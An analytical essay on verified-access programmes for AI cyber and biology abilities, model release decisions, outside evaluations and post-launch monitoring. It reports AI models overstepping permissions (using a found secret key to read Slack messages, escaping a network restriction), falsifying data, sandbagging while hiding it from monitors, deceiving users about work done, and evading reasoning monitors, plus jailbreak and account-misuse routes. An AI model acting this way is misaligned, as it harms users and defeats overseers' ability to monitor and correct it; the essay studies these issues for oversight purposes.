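Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were complaining that frontier models often refused their requests. OpenAI then reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the successor to the middle level. It lifts the filters around general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved users models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity.

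OpenAI has since tightened the Blue tier for its strongest models. By the end of November 2026, it was applying standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, but not from Astra.

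### What 92% and 3.5% measure

OpenAI tested how much legitimate security work its models would complete with and without Daybreak Blue. Both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws when Blue was on. The larger changes were in work that looks more like an attack:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
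| Writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra was already able to do most of this work, but the safeguards stopped it. If a defender has a list of 50 possible flaws like the ones in the test, she could prove about one of them with public access and about 46 with verified access. She can then repair the real ones first. The figures don't measure how much time she saves or whether the repairs reach her customers. They also don't separate the tasks Astra refused from the ones it tried and failed.

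Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of what OpenAI calls arbitrary cyber requests. The phrase suggests a random mixture, but the set consists of advanced tasks, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login system. OpenAI uses the same test to show how helpful its specialist models are:

| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
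| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI presents the 95% as good news for security researchers and the 3.5% as evidence that Blue has limits. Both readings are fair, because the set covers work that OpenAI reserves for Red, and the 3.5% means that Blue users who ask directly for that work rarely get it.

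These figures don't measure misuse by approved users. A dishonest employee with Blue access gets the same 92% as an honest one, and an exploit that proves a flaw in the company's copy of a program will often work on other copies. The tests also used direct requests, so they don't show how often a Blue user could get the other 96.5% by disguising the purpose or splitting up the work.

Developers could fill some of these gaps by having red-teamers start from an approved account instead of a public one. They could also test the application process by hiring people to apply with false credentials and counting how many are approved. After launch, it would help to know how many approved accounts the developer investigated, how many it suspended and how it identified them.

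### Changing a setting or training another model

Daybreak Blue changes the permissions on a model that other customers also use. The extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them, and then apply only to requests that turn them on. OpenAI can withdraw them without replacing the model, and the earlier capability tests still apply. But lifting a filter doesn't change what the model has learned to refuse, which is why Blue raised Sol's score on the advanced tasks only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

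OpenAI went further by training separate versions for verified users. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits, so OpenAI had to test its capabilities again before release. OpenAI rated it High, the same as Sol. The successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra, and OpenAI rated it Critical.

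The extra training made some results worse. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on the standard form of ExploitBench and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score on the second test to shorter, less detailed reports. Having a separate version also creates a security problem. Someone who stole either model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could run it without the filters, but only the ordinary model would still have its full training to refuse.

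Anthropic relies more on settings. It tested its three tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten attack-planning challenges, with five attempts at each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 of 50 |

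The model succeeds 67.6% of the time without any safeguards and 68% of the time with Red Team Access. Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share these abilities safely. The results support that claim for the Defense tier, where most members don't need to plan an attack in several stages. But the filters blocked nothing in the Red Team tier on this test, so safety there depends on whether Anthropic chose the right people and notices if one of them misuses the access.

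### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and sells the same model to the public, with more restrictions, as Claude Fable 5. In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 days later. It could launch with imprecise filters because approved defenders could get the blocked abilities through Mythos 5.

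Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, including water, power and healthcare organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's estimate that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

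A second programme let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks but gave them no access to Mythos. Anthropic merged the two programmes in October. Every tier now includes Mythos, but the safeguards depend on the tier, so users can no longer tell from the model's name how much it will do. A Defense member can use Mythos, for example, but it may still block an authorised break-in.

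Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This is generous, because new applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the Red Team tier is too limited for their work, while Anthropic chose Glasswing members based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Many members would presumably manage well with a lower tier. Giving each of them the lowest tier that covers its work would reduce the harm from a stolen account.

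### What defenders have done with the time

The main argument for giving defenders a strong model first is that they can repair their software before attackers have a model as good. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, the defenders' head start ends between December 2026 and June 2027.

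Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. The partners' total comes from 33 survey reports, averaging about 3,900 flaws each, so a few very large companies could account for most of it. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. That would be plausible if the rest of the roughly 200 members found as many on average, but members with impressive results may have been more willing to respond. The survey also had no comparison group to show how many flaws the same teams would have found with their older tools.

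Finding flaws now seems easier than repairing them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released repairs, about 7% of the flaws found. The real share may be higher, since a company can repair its internal software without announcing it. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) that repair teams could end up with "a giant backlog full of good intentions". Announcing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so customers who are slow to install the repair may be worse off for a while. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

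Individual accounts suggest large savings in labour. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes how one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, across 138 code repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Neither company is a neutral judge, and the account doesn't include the number of serious flaws the analyst missed. Since 30 November, verified US public-sector teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud.

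OpenAI's most striking results come from its own researchers, not from the defenders it has admitted. It released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November and reported that the model had found 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model had also helped write exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent checking has been limited.

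Reports also differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on other outlets, relays one account that the owners had patched everything and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for the Linux flaws. International Business Times mentions 304 critical findings that OpenAI disclosed with proposed patches. A proposed patch protects users only after the maintainers accept it and users install it. The Linux search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, which would be cheap for a defender or for a criminal group with a comparable model.

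### Who gets left out

Glasswing's first members were mostly American companies. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere pressed for access, and European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate it. The June expansion covered most of western Europe's larger economies, India, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa or Latin America, according to Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI separately restricts access in places it considers high-risk. Hospitals in those places run much the same software as hospitals in Germany, and their security teams may be smaller.

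Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect makes sense when there are only 200 places, because a repair to widely used software protects people who never joined the programme. But such a repair doesn't help a town's water company whose own control software is badly configured. Larger organisations also find the paperwork easier. A bank probably already has the security certificate and named testing team that Anthropic asks for, while a two-person firm has to assemble evidence for its application.

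Some security researchers say Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. The complaint is strongest where open models can already do the blocked task, because the restriction then hinders defenders but barely slows attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only Astra or Mythos has. Every few months, developers could check each restriction against what the best open models can do and drop the ones that no longer protect anyone.

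Cost is a separate obstacle. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Even with the subsidy, a small bank needs someone who can use the model and fix the problems it finds.

For many small organisations, a finished scan would be more useful than access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available through Claude Security, the company's scanning product. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Anthropic has since added free regular scans for open-source projects, and it accepts applications from firms that want to build defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

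A scanning service needs less information about its users because it only scans code and can't be used to attack a network, but it still has to check who owns the code.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. Anthropic requires Defense members to use multi-factor login and to replace API keys, which let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it requires login methods that resist phishing and no longer allows long-lived keys. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved networks by default, so a stolen key usually won't work from anywhere else.

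These measures do little against someone who is supposed to have access. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), mentions that a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its address and using a contractor's access. One blog is weak evidence for the details, but the route is plausible because large organisations give contractors access to many systems.

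The risk grows with the number of people admitted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing access or losing control of the account. An organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one case in a year, and one with 75 users about 7%. A programme with 5,000 users would average about five cases a year. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and the actual rate would have to be extremely low for a programme of that size to avoid all misuse.

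Monitoring has to work differently for these users. In the example of 10,000 applicants, about one admitted user in 4,000 is a criminal, but all admitted users ask for exploits. An alarm that goes off whenever someone writes an exploit would be useless. A better signal is a mismatch between the work and what the user said they would do, such as someone using a payroll company's account to probe a bank. OpenAI has added checks of this kind to GPT-6 Cyber, which compare the model's behaviour with what the user is authorised to do.

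Verification also deters misuse because it attaches a name to each request. An employee who knows the developer keeps records has more to lose than an anonymous user. The deterrent is weaker against a foreign intelligence service using a front company, and a year of business registration is a small expense for the service.

### Verified access for biologists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research admits vetted organisations, not individuals, so the graduate student whose respiratory-virus experiment kept failing would need her university to apply. OpenAI examines the institution and the intended use before allowing its ordinary models to give some dual-use help. It still blocks the highest-risk requests and continues monitoring. Anthropic likewise reserves the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1 for an access programme.

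Verifying institutions makes sense in biology because an experiment with a dangerous virus needs a suitable laboratory, trained staff and someone responsible for safety, whereas a lone security researcher can do valuable work on a laptop. A university or drug company also often has a committee that reviews risky experiments. In cybersecurity, the main question about purpose is whether the user has permission to test a particular system. In biology, even the owner of a laboratory may have no good reason to do a particular experiment, so the developer needs to know what the project is for and who supervises it.

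The argument for giving defenders a head start is also weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A security team that finds a flaw can repair it, and the exploit then stops working on every updated machine. A biologist who learns how to make a virus more dangerous hasn't made a vaccine, and nobody can withdraw the knowledge if it leaks. Access mostly helps by improving medicines, diagnostics and preparation for outbreaks. These benefits can be very large, but they don't cancel out the misuse the way a repair does.

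Insiders are also a greater worry. Novices in a laboratory trial struggled with materials and technique even with a model's help. A member of an approved laboratory already has the equipment and training, and may lack only help with the remaining scientific problem. Approval should therefore cover a specific project rather than all of biology, since a team developing a flu vaccine has no obvious need for help with toxins.

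Requiring an institutional affiliation will exclude some people who could do a lot of good, including independent scientists and small companies. Public-health laboratories in poorer countries may be the last to complete a foreign company's application, even though they may be the first to encounter a new outbreak. OpenAI could offer them a faster route through a health ministry or an established research partner. OpenAI's description of the biology programme has no figures like those for Daybreak Blue, so outsiders can't yet tell how many laboratories the programme has admitted or how much of their blocked work it restores.

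## Checking the evidence and deciding whether to release

With verified access, a developer can release a model to some users instead of to everyone or nobody. Before the developer chooses, someone has to consider the capability tests, red-team results and partners' complaints together and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI staff write two internal reports about a model that may have reached a threshold. The capabilities report describes what the model can do and which level it has reached. The safeguards report covers how the protections work, how testers attacked them and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on both, and the board can reverse decisions by the company's leaders.

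OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card as a summary of a longer internal report, which includes details that could help an attacker. Readers learn that the leaders found the safeguards sufficient for a public launch, but not how the advisory group reasoned or whether any of its members disagreed. OpenAI could publish a short account of any disagreement without revealing how to get around a filter.

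Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and, separately, periodic Risk Reports on the danger from its models as a whole. These reports can reveal a risk that builds up over several small releases, even if no single release is alarming. But models also come out between reports. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, was released only a few weeks after the August report, so readers had to rely on its system card.

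Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model has reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind reviews its safety case before an external launch. The developer must explain in the safety case why its evidence is sufficient, whereas readers given a list of test results have to work that out themselves. A weakness of all three processes is that the people who approve a release work for the company that will profit from it.

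### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Existing safeguards already cover what the model can do | GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 22 September with the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Restrict | The danger depends mainly on who is using the model | Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| Repair | Staff understand the fault and can test a fix | Jailbreaks that OpenAI's own search found in Astra's safeguards |
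| Delay | Important tests or protections are unfinished | Parts of Astra's development in August |
| Cancel | The model behaves badly even for honest users, and there is no quick fix | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

A developer can combine these. OpenAI delayed Astra, repaired its safeguards and then restricted who could use its most dangerous abilities.

### What outside evaluators had time to do

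A developer's own conclusions are more convincing if outsiders have checked them. How much an outside check adds depends on what the evaluators could see, how long they had, whether they depend on the developer, and whether they can publish what they find. For GPT-5.5 and Astra, time was often short:

| Evaluator and model | Access | Time | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release checkpoints, biology filters off | 2–9 April | Whether the released model, which was slightly different, would get the same results |
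| Apollo Research, Astra | A near-final version | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Whether Astra behaved well because it knew it was being tested |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Astra | The model's raw reasoning, in simulations and written tests | Limited, with no dates given | Whether Astra can evade monitors when it works as an agent |

OpenAI reports that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. That is reasonable if the released model differs little from the version SecureBio tested first, but if the second round had found something serious, customers would already have been using the model.

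In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo believes Astra's low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

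UK AISI studied two abilities that could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning down. Astra succeeded half the time on competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains. Astra followed instructions about this in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

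UK AISI didn't test whether Astra uses these abilities to evade monitors. It couldn't complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when it acts as an agent, which would have come closest to the way customers use Astra. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

UK AISI's freedom to publish mattered because customers could learn only from its later publication that Astra had done worse than its predecessors. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports UK AISI's finding that the model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's summary gives no figure for Sol. UK AISI published its own comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, and it showed that Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks far more often than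 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. The card's rates are lower than the 29.2% that UK AISI later gave for Astra, probably because they cover different conditions.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

On 7 August, OpenAI promised that relevant government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test Astra. Because OpenAI chooses the organizations, it can exclude a critical evaluator from testing the next release without giving a reason. An evaluator that knows this may soften its conclusions.

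Evaluators depend on developers to different degrees. The British government funds UK AISI, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it can't test a model before release unless the developer provides access. Private red-teaming companies know OpenAI's systems well after working on several launches, but they also have a reason to want the next contract. METR took free access and computing credits from developers for its earlier evaluations but no payment, though even an unpaid evaluator relies on developers to invite it to the next test.

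Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began working inside OpenAI in November, which could solve much of the problem with time and access. An embedded evaluator can follow a strange result for weeks, watch how a model changes during training and repeat a test on the version customers will get, little of which Apollo could do in three days.

It does less for independence. OpenAI still decides whom to let in, and people who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. Three terms would help:

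- a fixed contract that the developer can't end because it dislikes a finding
- the right to choose the questions
- the right to publish after a review limited to security and personal information

Developers could also pay into a common fund and let an independent body appoint the evaluators.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, even though it had just rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later it released the model, with limits on advanced cyber work.

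The evidence for safety is stronger on misuse than on unauthorised action by Astra itself. OpenAI had strengthened the refusals and monitors, four private red-teaming organisations had reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, and most customers could not use Astra for the most sensitive work. Each safeguard has gaps, but an attacker would have to get past all of them.

OpenAI's main evidence about Astra's own behaviour comes from a simulation. The company had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, with both starting from the same point in each task. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running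 service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces designed to make mistakes likely. With the default policy on when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused a harmful outcome 3.0% of the time and Sol 8.0%.

However, OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, staff told each model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

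OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests show that the model behaves better. This argument is partly circular, because the monitor in the coding simulation also relied on the model's reasoning. If Astra reveals less of its reasoning, the monitor may flag it less often even when it behaves just as badly.

This effect would have to be large to explain the whole difference between the two models. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, so that Sol's 73 flags represent about 81 real cases. If Astra also had 81 cases, the monitor would have caught only 42% of them. A drop that large is possible but unlikely, because many serious actions, such as deleting someone's data, are visible whatever the model writes in its reasoning. Astra probably did misbehave less than Sol, though perhaps not by the full 53% that OpenAI reports.

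*gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. It argues that if OpenAI means Astra is "better on the evals", OpenAI should say so. It also expects monitoring to be less effective because Astra is harder to monitor. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The caution is closer to what the tests can support, but OpenAI added it six days after the launch.

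Restricting cyber work was a sensible response to the risk of misuse. The case that Astra would stay within its permissions was weaker, and OpenAI should have waited for UK AISI to finish testing Astra as an agent. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the work for several weeks, so waiting a little longer would have been a relatively minor setback and would have addressed the largest gap in the outside evidence.

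OpenAI says it won't let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is. Publishing a figure before it tests the next model would make this promise much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

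The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety. An agent that tries harder to finish a job is more useful, but it may also try harder to get past a restriction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

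Verifying users' identities can keep a thief from using a model's hacking abilities, but it wouldn't have solved this problem. An honest payroll clerk would still suffer if the agent changed the wrong records and reported that it hadn't. The remaining choices were to fix the model, supervise it much more closely or hold it back.

Far less evidence is public for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra than for the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published a long card for GPT-6 Astra, with scores, methods and outside findings. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. Readers can't tell how much worse it did or what score would have been good enough. Some coverage also included UK AISI's results alongside the news, although the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, not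 GPT-6.1 Astra.

A developer has little incentive to document a model it won't sell, but other developers could learn a lot from one that failed. OpenAI could publish the names of the two tests, both models' scores and the required result. This probably wouldn't help an attacker, who can't use the unreleased model.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over behaviour its capability thresholds don't cover. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when announcing a new model would have been especially valuable. But one decision doesn't show that OpenAI always applies the same standard. By the end of November, its access programme for defenders covered a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing that model's results on the same two evaluations would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted it.

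Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger inside the company, because employees may still be able to use it. A decision not to release should state who can still run the model and under what controls.

### Competition and discretion

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company replaced this with a weaker commitment, under which it does not promise to stop if it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

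The argument for the change is that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones may set the pace. The paused company would also lose revenue, researchers and influence over how others behave. OpenAI's framework reflects a similar concern, since it lets the company relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

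But every leading company can make this argument at once. If each will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, none will pause in a close race, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. Each company also judges for itself how close its rivals are. In September, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, which suggests that they see the problem but don't expect to solve it alone.

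OpenAI showed in 2026 that some restraint is possible without an agreement. It paused training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer and shelved a model. But these delays were limited, and they don't show what a company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival continued.

Critics also complain that the tests now leave too much to the companies' judgement. OpenAI has retired several saturated tests and is considering retiring more. In a test of AI self-improvement, Astra solved about 78% of 41 real research problems that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but its written account doesn't give the threshold. The blogger thezvi made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological assessments.

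The developers can reply that fixed scores go out of date and that experts notice things a test misses. Astra's cyber rating supports this reply and shows that judgement doesn't always favour the company. OpenAI suspected that the model's perfect score on one public test was inflated, but it still rated Astra Critical after weighing newer tests and its experts' assessments.

Developers should therefore be free to use judgement to make a decision stricter, but should have to meet a higher standard to make it more lenient. If a model exceeds an indicative threshold but the company decides the model isn't dangerous, the company should publish its reasons and have an outside evaluator review them before launch.

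### What the law requires

The main laws in force leave the release decision with the developer. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026, and it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply with the Act.

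California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

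The Californian law also affects how companies can change their thresholds. A developer can still lower its standards, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose similar duties on large developers and require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The federal scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August, is voluntary.

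These rules give outsiders more to check, but a company can meet many of them by publishing a vague framework and following it. A company that commits to specific scores takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider all the evidence. Regulators could reduce this incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state what result would delay a release.

### What has to continue after launch

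The first task after launch is to watch what the model does. Astra's misalignment monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. According to OpenAI, the monitor doesn't cover one of the company's API interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another, it can send an alert about certain requests but can't pause the work, because the requests aren't linked to one another.

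Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Some may also want to read summaries of the agent's reasoning, but up to 80% of these were missing in UK AISI's long simulated cyber tasks. A customer that plans to use the summaries to supervise Astra should first check how many it receives.

Developers should report how long monitoring takes to raise an alarm and how long they then take to respond, because an agent can still do damage after a fast alarm if the response is slow. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

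The second task is to repair the safeguards after launch. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks. As before launch, staff have to test each fix against variations of the attack and check whether it blocks legitimate work more often.

Third, the developer has to correct its published evidence. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in September. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's scores on medical tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. The card logs these changes by date, which is good practice. The log would be more useful if it showed the old figures beside the new ones, so that anyone who had relied on the old figures could see whether the difference mattered.

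A model's score can change because the test has changed. OpenAI first reported that Sol tried to get round a blocked action in 5% of runs, but on a slightly updated version of the same test the figure was 7.3%. A reader who compared a new model's score on the updated test with Sol's original 5% could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour.

Finally, the developer has to test again when something important changes, even if the model is the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs all day has many more chances to exceed its permissions than a chatbot that answers one question.

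| Change after launch | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Capabilities, refusals and whether it stays within its permissions |
| A stricter or looser filter | Old jailbreaks, and how often the filter blocks legitimate work |
| New tools, or longer work without supervision | Whether the model exceeds its permissions, and whether monitors can stop it |
| Better prompts or software from outside the company | Capabilities, even if the developer has changed nothing |

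Someone may find a way to get much better performance from a model months after its launch. Developers can easily miss this because it doesn't depend on anything they do. They should therefore schedule new capability tests for as long as a model is available, instead of waiting until they have a new version to release.
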